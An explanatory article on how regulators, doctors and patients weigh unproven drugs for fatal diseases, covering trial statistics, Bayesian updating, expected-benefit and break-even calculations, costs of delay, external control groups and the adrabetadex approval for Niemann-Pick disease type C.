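# Deciding whether to approve or take an unproven treatment for a fatal disease

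## The decision and the people who make it

When a disease kills most people who have it within a few years, and existing treatments do little to slow it, regulators, doctors and patients may have to judge a new drug on very little evidence. The drug may be useless, or its side effects may spoil the time a patient has left. But if the drug works, refusing it or waiting for larger trials to finish also harms patients, who go on dying in the meantime. Statisticians and decision theorists have developed methods for comparing the uncertain harm of such a drug with the nearly certain harm of the disease, and regulators use some of them.

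Suppose a man in his fifties has a disease that kills half of its patients within two years of diagnosis. A company has tested a new drug in a single trial of a hundred people, and those who got it seemed to live somewhat longer than those who did not. He can choose whether to take it only after several other people have made their own decisions.

### Who decides what

The sponsor, the company or research group developing the drug, first chooses the disease, the dose, the kind of patient and the outcome to measure. In the United States it must then send its animal study results, manufacturing details and study plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medicines. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, a review team has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold, and holds are rare. The agency also offers advice on trial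 design, but the sponsor is free to ignore it, so the agency mostly judges the evidence that sponsors chose to collect.

After the trials, the sponsor asks the FDA for permission to sell the drug. *Special FDA designations for drug development* (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agency's reviewers assess the request. They look at the disease and its existing treatments, then weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, counting missing data and unstudied groups of patients as part of the uncertainty. Finally, they consider how to manage any risk that remains after approval. The agency has ten months for the review. It may ask a committee of outside experts for a recommendation, but it doesn't have to follow it. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that its committee had not recommended.

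Approval allows a company to sell a drug, but a doctor still has to prescribe it and the patient has to agree to take it. If the drug isn't approved yet, the doctor has to request access on the patient's behalf. These people can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they stand to lose different things. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the example of people dying of pancreatic cancer, who may worry less about a drug's dangerous side effects than the company selling it does, since its shareholders would pay for a wrongful death lawsuit. The regulator makes one decision for thousands of patients it will never meet.

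### Trial phases and the control group

Drugs normally pass through three phases of human trials before approval. The figures below come from the FDA's guide.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
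| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and find rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

The man's drug is in a phase 2 trial with a hundred patients. The FDA notes that trials of this size are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. By the agency's figures, only 8 to 10 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 2 get through both phase 2 and phase 3.

To learn what a drug does, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign participants to get the drug or to join a control group, which gets a placebo or, where one exists, the standard treatment. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, fitness and severity of disease, and in ways that no one has thought to measure. A later difference between them is then due either to the drug or to luck, and researchers can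 calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference at least that large. Without a control group, good results could also mean that the patients who got the drug were healthier from the start.

Randomisation has a downside, which is most serious in a fatal disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that at least half of the people in an evenly split placebo trial receive something ineffective. This is only the placebo group if the drug works, but everyone in the trial if it does not.

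### The hazard ratio

Trials in fatal diseases often report their main result as a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which patients die at a given moment, among those still alive. The hazard ratio is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio of 0.70 means treated patients die at a 30% lower rate.

A hazard ratio of 0.70 does not mean 30% fewer deaths or 30% longer life. If the man's disease has a constant hazard and half of untreated patients die within two years, 62 of every 100 patients on the drug are alive at two years, against 50 without it. At five years, 30 are alive with the drug and 18 without it. Median survival, the time by which half the patients have died, rises from 24 months to about 34. If median survival without the drug were six months, the same ratio would add less than three months. A patient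 can therefore learn little from a hazard ratio unless he also knows how long people live without the drug.

In real results too, a difference can look large as a ratio but small in months. Michaeli and colleagues cite an analysis of 455 FDA-approved uses of cancer drugs, which measured the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died. Drugs for rare cancers had a hazard ratio of 0.51 on this measure and other cancer drugs 0.64, but the gains in time were 3.3 months and 2.8 months.

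### Two kinds of error

A regulator can make two kinds of error. A type I error is approving a drug that does not work, and a type II error is rejecting a drug that does. The power of a trial is the probability that it succeeds if the drug has the effect the trial's designers hope for. A trial with 80% power will fail to detect that effect one time in five.

For a given number of patients, lowering the risk of one type of error raises the risk of the other. A regulator could avoid every type I error by rejecting every drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo write that the usual compromise is to hold the type I error rate at 2.5% and recruit enough patients for a power of about 80%. The 2.5% is "one-sided", meaning it counts only false results that favour the drug. They write that both numbers are somewhat arbitrary and came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing. They also dispute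 that one threshold can suit every disease.

The arithmetic shows what a hundred patients can and cannot establish. For a survival trial with two equal groups, statisticians can turn the result into a score, Z, which is approximately

Z = −ln(hazard ratio) × √(number of deaths ÷ 4)

This score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1. If the drug does nothing, Z averages zero and exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials, so 1.96 is the passing mark. Suppose the man's drug does work, with a true hazard ratio of 0.70, and researchers follow all hundred patients for three years. About 58 of them will die. Z will then average 1.36, and the trial will have only about a 27% chance of passing, even though the drug adds ten months to median survival.

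Raising the power to 80% takes about 247 deaths, which means following some 420 patients for the same three years, the size of a phase 3 trial. If a drug's true hazard ratio is 0.70, the small trial will also overstate its benefit whenever it succeeds, because with 58 deaths it can succeed only if the observed ratio is about 0.60 or lower.

Regulators can also guard against luck by asking for a second trial. The FDA long relied on two, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one trial backed by other evidence, and most cancer approvals have rested on one. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced in February that a single trial with supporting evidence would become the norm. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad a fellow official. They fairly present the statistical case for the old rule, which is that of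 10,000 useless drugs, 250 will pass one trial by luck and only 6 will pass two. But they argue that biological evidence now provides much of the assurance a second trial used to provide, and that a second trial doesn't help if both have a poor control group or a dubious outcome measure.

Requiring two successful trials also raises the chance of rejecting a drug that works. If each trial has 80% power, an effective drug passes both only 64% of the time.

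The new default may not last. Makary resigned a few months later, and in July the agency's temporary head, Kyle Diamantas, retreated from some of the policies that Makary had announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. It is unclear whether the one-trial default is among them. Sara Brenner replaced Diamantas in December, also as a temporary head, according to Gardner (2026), *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

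### From a trial result to a probability

The 2.5% is easy to misread. It is the probability that a useless drug passes the trial. What the man wants to know is the probability that a drug which has passed is useless, and that can be far higher. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' rule, which has a simple form when probabilities are written as odds:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × likelihood ratio

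The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the drug works than if it does not. For a successful trial, it is the power divided by the type I error rate.

If the man's drug had one chance in ten of working before the trial, the odds were 1 to 9. That chance is close to the FDA's figure for drugs entering phase 2, though the match is loose because sponsors also drop drugs over side effects or lack of money. A success in the hundred-patient trial has a likelihood ratio of 0.27 ÷ 0.025, or about 11, which raises the odds to 11 to 9, a probability of 55%. The drug is then only a little more likely than not to work, even though the result is "statistically significant". A success in the larger trial, which has 80% power, would have a likelihood ratio of 32 and raise the probability to 78%.

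A failed trial is also informative, but much less so if the trial is small. Failure in the hundred-patient trial would have lowered the probability from 10% to about 8%, while failure in the larger trial would have lowered it to about 2%.

The estimate depends on how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial. Someone who gave it a one-in-three chance beforehand would now, on the same data, put the chance at 85%. Much of the disagreement over drugs like this one is about that starting estimate.

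The example allows only two possibilities, a hazard ratio of 0.70 or no effect. In practice the effect could take many values, so statisticians give each of them a probability. These probabilities form the prior distribution before the trial, and the posterior distribution once Bayes' rule has been used to update them with the trial's data. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from January, accepts this approach for a trial's main analysis. It asks sponsors to fix and justify the prior distribution in advance, which stops them from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results.

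### Ways to get a drug early

Four routes can bring a drug to patients before the usual evidence is complete. Two of them open the market to everyone with the disease:

- Under accelerated approval, the FDA permits sale because the drug improves an early or indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and the sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists.
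- Conditional approval is the European Union's counterpart, a one-year renewable licence for a drug that meets an unmet need, which the company keeps by completing the missing studies.

The other two serve individual patients while the drug remains unapproved:

- Under expanded access, the FDA lets a doctor treat a seriously ill patient who has no good alternative and cannot join a trial, provided that the company agrees to supply the drug.
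- Right-to-try laws, which the United States adopted nationally in 2018, let a patient with a life-threatening disease ask the company directly for a drug that has finished phase 1, without the FDA's permission, though the company may refuse.

Accelerated approval relies on indirect measures known as surrogate endpoints. The leukaemia drug imatinib, for instance, won approval in 2001 based on patients' blood counts, as Prasad and Makary recall, and deaths from the disease later fell sharply. Not every surrogate predicts a benefit to patients. In another draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA acknowledges that patients may face the risks of a drug that is never shown to benefit them. The agency therefore generally intends to withhold accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial has begun to enrol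 patients. Michaeli and colleagues count 103 accelerated approvals among the 666 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2003 to 2022.

### What the decision needs

Anyone deciding about the man's drug needs the same few quantities, whichever route is open. The starting point is the status quo, which is the best care he can get without the drug and how his disease progresses with that care. Under the status quo, he has a 50% chance of dying within two years.

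If he takes the drug, he might live longer, gain nothing and suffer side effects, or die sooner than he would have otherwise. Each outcome needs a probability. The trial provides some evidence about survival but very little about rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in a hundred, there is a 60% chance that none of the fifty people who took the drug had it.

The last quantity is the value of each outcome to the patient, which no trial can measure. He may value ten more months highly if he can spend them at home, but much less if he would spend them in hospital.

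## Comparing treatment with no treatment by expected outcome

A drug's expected net benefit is the sum of the gains and losses in all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Going without the drug counts as zero, so a positive total means that taking it is better on average, given what people know at the time. The drug may still turn out to be useless or harmful.

Doctors can include an unknown risk in a drug's expected outcome by listing what the risk might be and assigning a probability to each possibility. Suppose a drug may have a side effect that kills soon after the first dose, and nobody knows how often. Doctors estimate a 60% chance that it never happens, a 30% chance that it kills 2% of patients and a 10% chance that it kills 10%. A patient's chance of dying from it is then 0.3 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.6%. If she would otherwise have lived 12 months, the side effect shortens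 her life by an average of 0.016 × 12 months, or about six days.

A drug known to kill 1.6% of patients would take the same six days off her life expectancy. She can therefore compare the drug with no treatment without knowing the exact rate, though the uncertainty matters for other decisions, such as whether to test the drug further. The probabilities are judgements based on similar drugs, animal studies and expert opinion, and they may be badly wrong.

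### A drug that probably won't help

Suppose a woman has a disease that untreated patients survive for 12 months on average. A new drug might lengthen that average a lot or a little, leave it unchanged, or shorten it. In every case, she considers the side effects as bad as losing one month of life. The table shows the expected net benefit, first with her doctor's estimates and then with the chance of each benefit halved.

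| Effect on average survival | Net effect after side effects (months) | Doctor's probability | Contribution (months) | Lower probability | Contribution (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months longer | +23 | 10% | +2.30 | 5% | +1.15 |
| 6 months longer | +5 | 20% | +1.00 | 10% | +0.50 |
| No change | −1 | 50% | −0.50 | 65% | −0.65 |
| 4 months shorter | −5 | 20% | −1.00 | 20% | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | 100% | **+1.80** | 100% | **0** |

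On the doctor's estimates, the drug is worth an extra 1.8 months on average. But it has a 70% chance of leaving her worse off than no treatment, and the most likely result is that she has side effects and no benefit. The average is still positive because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses, and the 10% chance of two more years is enough to outweigh all the losses combined.

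The result is also sensitive to the doctor's estimates. Halving both chances of benefit, with the drug's dangers unchanged, would reduce it to zero. Two well-informed doctors could easily disagree by that much, and a trial of a hundred people might not settle the disagreement. The result depends just as much on how the woman values the outcomes. If she thought the side effects were as bad as losing 2.8 months, the total would be zero even with the doctor's original estimates. The total could also understate the drug's worth to her if she most wants a chance of living for years.

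### The break-even probability

For a drug with only two possible outcomes, a short formula gives the lowest chance of success that makes it worth taking. Let B be the net gain if the drug works, H the net harm if it fails, and p the probability that it works. The expected net benefit is

pB − (1 − p)H

which is zero when p equals

p* = H ÷ (B + H)

If success would extend life by 12 months and failure would shorten it by 2, the break-even probability p* is 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%. The drug is worth taking if its chance of working is higher than that. If the possible gain is 24 months, p* falls to about 8%, and if it is 3 months, p* rises to 40%. Anyone who turns down the drug with the 12-month gain in order to live longer on average is in effect judging that its chance of working is below 14%, even if they say only that the drug is too uncertain.

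The formula comes from research on diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how sure a doctor should be that a patient has a disease before testing for it or treating it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the simplest case, in which no further test is available. In this case, p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The same algebra applies to an unproven drug for a fatal disease, where the diagnosis is usually certain and the doubt is about the drug.

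A regulator can reach the same result by weighing the two kinds of error. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) assigns a loss of 1 to rejecting a drug that works and a loss of K to approving one that doesn't. To minimize the expected loss, the regulator should approve the drug unless the probability that it doesn't work exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + K). In the example, K is 2 ÷ 12, so the cut-off is an 86% chance that the drug doesn't work, or a 14% chance that it does.

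Djulbegovic and colleagues also derive a threshold for patients whose diagnosis is certain. It tells a doctor to treat if

risk without treatment > harm from treatment ÷ relative reduction in risk

The man in the earlier example has a 50% chance of dying within two years. If his drug works, it lowers that to 38%, a relative reduction of 24%. After one successful small trial, the chance that it works was 55%, so the expected reduction is about 13%. Suppose the drug also kills 3% of the people who take it. Treatment then makes sense for anyone whose two-year risk is above 23%, and his is well above that. A patient can also give harms from treatment extra weight in the formula. If he considers a death from the drug twice as bad as a death from the disease, the threshold rises to 45%, and treatment only just makes sense for him. That weighting might be reasonable, because a fatal side effect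 in the first month would take away time he might otherwise have had.

### Worst case and spread

The woman's expected harm is 1.8 months. One month comes from the side effects, which are certain, and 0.8 from a 20% chance of losing four months. Her expected gain before subtracting harm is 3.6 months. In the worst case she loses the equivalent of five months. If new data lowered the chance of shorter survival from 20% to 1%, her expected harm would fall to about one month, but the worst case would still be five. Someone who considered only the worst case would ignore that data, so worst-case rules appeal mainly to people who don't trust the probabilities at all.

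A wide spread of outcomes can come from a chance of large benefit as well as from a risk of harm. The standard deviation of the woman's result is 7.8 months, more than four times the expected benefit, but three quarters of the variance comes from the 10% chance of living two years longer. Without that chance, the drug would be more predictable but a bad choice. Some patients dislike not knowing what will happen to them, and they can count that against treatment.

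### The "nothing to lose" argument

*Nothing to lose*, a study based on interviews with people who had incurable cancer and staff involved in offering them trials, found that both groups thought patients had nothing to lose by trying an unproven drug. The three patients who declined a trial also felt they had nothing to lose by saying no. They chose standard chemotherapy, which seemed safer to them.

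The argument is partly right, because a drug cannot take away more life than the patient has left. A 1% risk of sudden death shortens the woman's life by an average of about four days, compared with almost five months for a healthy person with 40 years to live. Dying patients can therefore reasonably accept risks that would be unreasonable for others, but they still have some life to lose.

American courts considered the argument in the 1970s, when cancer patients sued for access to laetrile, a substance related to a compound in fruit kernels. An appeals court sided with the patients, reasoning that standards of safety and effectiveness could not apply to people who would "die of cancer regardless of what may be done". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Rutherford* (Marshall, 1979). Marshall wrote that a drug is unsafe for anyone, including the terminally ill, if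 the possibility of benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure. This is close to a definition of expected net benefit. He also pointed out that the appeals court had allowed laetrile only by injection, apparently because of evidence that it was toxic when swallowed. The appeals court had therefore accepted that dying patients could be harmed.

Marshall's other objection was that doctors often can't tell who is terminally ill until afterwards. Some patients whom doctors consider terminal would respond to conventional treatment, and they could lose far more than a few months of life by giving it up. Patients who have already tried every standard treatment don't face this risk. Because the court was interpreting a law, Congress remained free to make an exception for the dying, and it partly did so with the right-to-try law of 2018.

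US rules on expanded access, published online in the eCFR, require the doctor to determine that the drug's probable risk to the patient is no greater than the disease's. This comparison would be misleading by itself, because a patient who takes the drug still has the disease and so faces both risks. A useless drug that kills one patient in five would pass the test if the disease kills nine in ten. The regulations deal with this by also requiring the FDA to find that the potential benefit justifies the potential risks.

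A treatment can also use up a patient's time without shortening life. Gupta, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Time Toxicity of Cancer Treatment in the CCTG CO.17 Trial*, reanalyzed a trial of 572 people with advanced colorectal cancer. Half had received weekly infusions of cetuximab and half had received only supportive care. Median survival was 6.1 months with the drug and 4.6 months without it. Patients had to visit a clinic or stay in hospital on a median of 28 days with cetuximab and 10 days without it. They had a median of 140 days at home with the drug and 121 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

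The measure is crude because it counts a day with an hour-long blood test as a whole day lost and treats every day at home as equally good. Cetuximab is not unusual. People with advanced solid cancers have contact with the health system on about 20% to 33% of their remaining days, according to *Health Care Contact Days and Outcomes in Clinical Trials vs Routine Care*. Many cancer drugs extend life by only two or three months, and treatment, travel and hospital stays take up about that much time, according to *Characterizing and Addressing the Financial, Time, and Administrative Burdens of Cancer*.

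Weekly visits could change the woman's decision. Over a year they would take 52 days, or 1.7 months. If she considered those days completely lost, her expected net benefit would fall from 1.8 months to almost nothing. She could limit the loss by stopping early if the drug didn't seem to help. In the cetuximab trial, the median patient stayed on the drug for only eight weeks.

She may also lose the chance to try something better. Trials often exclude people who have recently taken another experimental drug. Raus (2016), in *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs*, cites research suggesting that phase 1 trials can turn away 20% to 35% of candidates because of poor physical condition, so a drug that weakens a patient may also make her ineligible. If taking the drug means the woman loses a one-in-ten chance of living six months longer, that subtracts another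 0.6 months from the total, enough to make it negative.

Raus adds that patients in some countries have to pay for unapproved drugs, and that insurers may not cover treatment for resulting injuries. *The 'false hope' argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs* examines another objection, that patients will miss out on good palliative care and a peaceful death. Doctors can prevent this loss by providing palliative care alongside the drug, so it belongs in the calculation only when they don't.

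Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, argues that delays in research kill more people than they save. He imagines members of an ethics board catching the fatal disease whose trials they have been holding up, and predicts that they would meet more often and accept more risk. This is plausible, and a good reason to ask whether boards give enough weight to the harm delay causes. But the infected members would still be right to turn down a drug with a 5% chance of working if they needed 14% to break even. Pearce's main claim is that patients should weigh such odds themselves, and a patient could agree with him and still refuse a particular drug.

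### When every patient faces the same unknown

A regulator has to make this comparison for a whole population. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a simple version of the problem, in which a planner must give every patient the same treatment and wants the best average outcome. Approval is less strict because patients can still refuse the drug. If 1,000 people like the woman take it, the expected gain after allowing for side effects is 1,800 months of life, or 150 years.

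With so many patients, good and bad luck that affects each patient separately, such as an unusual allergic reaction, will cancel out, but doubt about the drug's average effect won't, because that effect applies to the whole group. If the drug shortens average survival by four months, treating more people makes the total loss larger.

If each patient's result were a separate draw from the woman's table, the total gain would almost certainly be between 110 and 190 years. Because the patients share the same drug, the possible totals are much further apart:

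- a 10% chance of gaining about 1,900 years
- a 20% chance of gaining about 420 years
- a 50% chance of losing about 80 years
- a 20% chance of losing about 420 years

Someone who counts only expected life-years should be indifferent between the two situations. The expected total is 150 years in both, because expected values add up the same way whether or not patients' results are connected. On this view the regulator should approve the drug, despite a 70% chance that patients as a group will be worse off.

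Others think it matters whether the outcomes are linked. Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, compares a charity whose work either succeeds everywhere or fails everywhere with one that supports many unrelated projects. A utilitarian donor picks whichever has the higher expected benefit, however small the difference. Another donor might accept a slightly lower expected benefit to avoid the chance that all the money is wasted. Bovens doesn't consider this donor unreasonable.

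He measures this kind of caution with a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed average outcome that the decision-maker would consider exactly as good as the gamble. If x is the average outcome for the group in each possible case and p is the probability of that case, then

certainty equivalent = (sum of p × x^(1−β))^(1 ÷ (1−β))

where a higher β means more caution, and β = 0 gives the ordinary expected value. (The formula needs a different form at β = 1.) With the woman's drug, the patients' average survival after side effects would be 35, 17, 11 or 7 months, and the expected value is 13.8. At β = 0.5 the certainty equivalent is 13.0 months, still better than the 12 months they would have without the drug. At β = 2 it is 11.3, and the regulator should refuse. If the patients' results were independent, the group's average would be close to 13.8 months whatever happened, and even the more cautious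 regulator would approve.

This caution can have unattractive results. Bovens cites the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk equally. Suppose one policy is certain to kill one of two people and spare the other, while a second gives each an independent 50% chance of dying. A cautious decision-maker prefers the first policy because it rules out the death of both, even though it sacrifices one person. Sharing risk has some appeal for people who dislike inequality, since patients do well or badly together.

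A regulator also has less reason for caution if it considers many drugs together. The FDA approves dozens of new drugs in a typical year. If it approved 100 drugs with the same odds as the woman's, each for the same number of patients, the average gain would be 1.8 months, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The approvals would have about a 1% chance of doing more harm than good overall. This assumes that the errors are unrelated, but many approvals could fail together if they relied on the same misleading surrogate endpoint. Success with other drugs also wouldn't help the patients who had taken a harmful one.

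A treatment may not affect all patients equally. Later analyses of the cetuximab trial found that the drug worked only in people whose tumours had no mutation in the K-ras gene. Their median survival was 9.5 months with the drug and 4.8 without it, and they gained about 54 days at home. People with the mutation gained little or no survival time or time at home, and spent about twice as many days in care. Nobody knew this when the trial began, so the best available estimate was an average that fitted neither group. Doctors now test for the mutation and give cetuximab only to patients who don't have it.

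## What happens to patients if the drug is withheld

Withholding a drug causes only the harm that the drug would have prevented, which can be a small part of the harm the disease does. If the man's drug works, 38 of every 100 patients die within two years instead of 50, so withholding it would lead to 12 extra deaths. With a 55% chance that it works, the expected number of extra deaths is 0.55 × 12, or 6.6 per 100 patients, before subtracting any harm from side effects.

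A high death rate leaves more room for a drug to help, but it isn't evidence that the drug works. If a drug lowers the risk of death from 95% to 94%, withholding it from 100 patients leads to one more death on average, and the other 94 would die even with the drug. To estimate how many deaths a drug would prevent, researchers need to know how patients fare without it.

### How long untreated patients live

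A natural-history study follows patients who receive the usual care and records how their symptoms progress and when they die. A registry gathers similar records from many clinics, often over many years. Researchers use these records to draw a survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive at each point in time.

Some patients leave a study before anyone knows how long they will live. Suppose a registry follows ten children. Two die in the first year, two others move away at the end of it, and three of the remaining six die in the second year. The chance of surviving is 8 in 10 for the first year and 3 in 6 for the second, so two-year survival is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Counting the children who moved as survivors would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 38%. This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that patients who leave have the same prospects as those who stay.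 If families stop coming because a child is too ill to travel, the survival estimate will be too high.

A single curve can also combine patients with very different prospects. Niemann-Pick disease type C (NPC) is an inherited disorder in which cholesterol and other fats build up in cells, particularly in the brain, and patients gradually lose the ability to walk and swallow. Its course ranges from rapid death in newborns to slow progression that begins in adulthood (Berry-Kravis, 2026). Children whose neurological symptoms begin before age two die at 5.6 years on average, and those whose symptoms begin between two and six die at 13.4 (Gerlach, 2026, *Adrabetadex Becomes First Therapy Shown to Extend Survival*). An even mix of the two groups would have an average age at death of 9.5 years, which is typical of neither group.

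The average survival time is even less useful for a patient who has already lived longer than it. A child whose symptoms began at age one and who is now eight has outlived the average for his group, so his parents need to know how long children like him live after reaching eight.

Outcomes without the new drug can also improve while researchers collect data. Doctors have treated many NPC patients with miglustat, a drug that reduces the build-up of fats. *Therapeutic Interventions in Niemann–Pick Disease Type C*, a review by Nafees, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), includes a French study in which neurological symptoms improved or held steady in six of eight children with onset between the ages of two and six, but in only one of eight with earlier onset. Miglustat may not lengthen life, but old records could be a poor guide to how children fare today.

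### What a year of delay costs

If a disease kills about as many people each year as develop it, there is a simple estimate of what a year's delay costs:

expected loss = deaths during the delay × average extra life if the drug works × chance that it works

Suppose the man's disease kills 1,000 people a year and the hazard is constant. Patients then live about 35 months on average without the drug and 49 with it, a gain of 14.8 months before rounding. These averages are longer than the medians because a few patients live for many years. Everyone who dies during the delay misses that gain. Patients who survive can still start the drug, and because the hazard is constant, they gain as much from it as they would have a year earlier. The expected loss is 1,000 × 14.8 × 0.55, or about 8,160 months of life.

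Delay also protects patients from a drug that may be useless. If taking a useless drug is as bad as losing two months of life, a year's delay avoids an expected 900 months of harm (1,000 × 2 × 0.45). The net loss is then about 7,260 months (605 years) of life for each year of review, or about 50 years for each month.

The drug only postpones death, so a year's delay does not cause 1,000 deaths. On these figures, each person who dies waiting loses an expected seven months. The estimate is too low for diseases that destroy brain cells, because patients who survive the delay may have lost abilities that no drug can restore. But it is too high if many patients can get the drug before approval, or if doctors are slow to prescribe it afterwards.

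In 2026 the FDA extended its review of adrabetadex, a drug for Niemann-Pick disease type C (NPC), by three months after the company submitted a large amendment, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA extends adrabetadex NDA review for infantile-onset Niemann-Pick disease type C* (2026). NPC affects about one in 150,000 births, and the United States has around 3.6 million births a year, so about 24 Americans are born with it each year. pharmaphorum's *Beren's Niemann-Pick drug Lembaz cleared by FDA* (2026) cites FDA estimates that fit this figure: a few hundred Americans have the disease, and they live for about 13 years on average.

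If about 24 patients die each year, about six would die during the three-month extension. Median survival in the FDA's analysis was 3.6 years longer with the drug. If the drug works and each of the six lost that much, the total loss was about 22 years of life. The true figure is probably lower, because the drug is meant only for patients whose symptoms began before age six, and eligible patients could already get it through expanded access.

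### Control groups from outside the trial

Natural-history records can also provide a control group. When a disease is rare, a sponsor may not find enough patients for a randomised trial, and parents may not want to risk their child being given a placebo. The sponsor can instead give every patient the drug and compare them with an external control, a group of untreated patients from a registry or earlier study. But without random assignment, the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the drug.

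Selection can make an ineffective drug appear to extend life. Suppose 70% of the children in an NPC registry had symptoms before age two, but only 30% of the children in a trial did. With the average ages at death above, the registry children would die at about 7.9 years on average and the trial children at about 11.1, even if the drug did nothing. Researchers can remove this difference by matching each treated child with untreated children whose symptoms began at a similar age. They can't as easily match on things that registries rarely record, such as whether a family can travel to a hospital every two weeks.

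Better supportive care can also make a drug look more effective than it is. Children in a recent trial may have had feeding tubes, treatment for seizures and regular visits to specialists that children in an older registry did not get. If the children in the trial live longer, researchers may credit the drug for a benefit that came from the care.

A less obvious problem is immortal time, a period when treated patients could not have died because they had to survive it to get the drug. Suppose people with the man's disease enter a trial of a useless drug a year after diagnosis, and half of them die within two years of entering. Their median survival is 36 months from diagnosis, compared with 24 months for everyone with the disease. The drug seems to add a year of life, more than the ten months that a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70 would really add. To avoid this, researchers should measure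 survival from the first dose and use only controls who were still alive at the same stage of the disease.

Survival also looks longer if doctors diagnose the disease earlier. When a genetic test finds a disease a year before symptoms would have revealed it, survival from diagnosis increases by a year even though nobody lives longer. Using different starting points for the two groups can bias a comparison against the drug. If researchers count survival from the first dose in treated patients but from the first symptom in controls, the treated patients are further into the disease when counting begins and have less time left.

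### The adrabetadex approval

On 17 November 2026 the FDA (2026) approved adrabetadex for NPC patients whose neurological symptoms began before age six. Doctors inject the drug into the spinal canal every two weeks. The agency compared 36 treated patients with a matched external control group. Median survival was 8.5 years with the drug and 4.9 years without it, and the treated patients had a 55% lower risk of death. The FDA had already approved two other drugs for NPC, but nobody had shown that either one reduces the risk of death.

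The sponsor submitted the survival comparison as its single main study, with biomarkers (chemical signs of the disease) as supporting evidence, according to Practical Neurology's *New Drug Application Submitted for Investigational Therapy for Infantile-Onset Niemann-Pick Disease*. Mandos Health's *Data Analyses Show Benefit for Individuals With Infantile-Onset Niemann-Pick Disease Type C* (2025) reports that the controls came from four disease databases or publications. The researchers matched patients on age, age at first neurological symptoms and use of miglustat, which should remove much of the bias from immortal time and from mixing fast and slow forms of the disease.

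The main worry is that the groups may not have been comparable to begin with, which the usual statistical test doesn't check. Luck is a smaller worry, because a hazard ratio of 0.45 between two groups of equal size passes that test once about 24 patients have died.

In an earlier trial of the same drug, then called VTS-270, researchers randomly assigned 56 patients aged 4 to 21 to the drug or a sham procedure for a year. The results were disappointing, and Nafees and colleagues' review gives the main figures.

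| | Adrabetadex | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 38 | 18 |
| Average change in symptom score (higher is worse) | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Patients stable or better on the full symptom scale | 22 (58%) | 13 (72%) |
| Patients rated stable or better by a doctor | 23 (61%) | 7 (39%) |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 19 (50%) | 3 (17%) |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |

The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of benefit, according to the trial's record in the EU Clinical Trials Register, *A Phase 2b/3 Prospective, Randomized, Double-blind, Sham-controlled Trial of VTS-270* (2015). *Myelin Defects in Niemann–Pick Type C Disease* reports that Mallinckrodt, the sponsor at the time, stopped developing the drug in January 2021 because it judged that the risks outweighed the benefits. Another company took over the drug and kept supplying it through expanded access.

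The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. The trial measured symptoms for one year, and two deaths were too few to show whether the drug extends life. It also excluded children under four, although the disease progresses fastest when it begins early. Labroots reported that neither group got worse during the year, so there was little decline for the drug to slow. Longer follow-up could not settle the question either, because all patients who completed the year could take the drug in the next phase. Some of the 36 patients in the FDA's survival analysis came from this same trial.

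But the trial also gives a reason to distrust external controls for this disease. In an earlier study, researchers compared 14 treated patients with 21 from a natural-history study. The treated patients worsened by 1.2 points a year on a severity scale and the untreated ones by 2.9. Half of the treated patients were stable or improved, compared with none of the untreated. In the randomised trial, however, 13 of the 18 patients who got the sham procedure were stable or improved. The studies differed in scoring and length of follow-up, but the gap between the two untreated groups is still large. Most of the drug's apparent benefit in the earlier study may have come from the choice of controls.

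Death is a more reliable measure than a symptom score because no one can misjudge it out of hope. But survival results can still depend on which patients stay in the treated group. After June 2021, the European trial rules let patients continue only if they seemed to be benefiting. This doesn't bias a survival analysis that counts every patient from the first dose, but an analysis that includes only those who continued will make the drug look better than it is.

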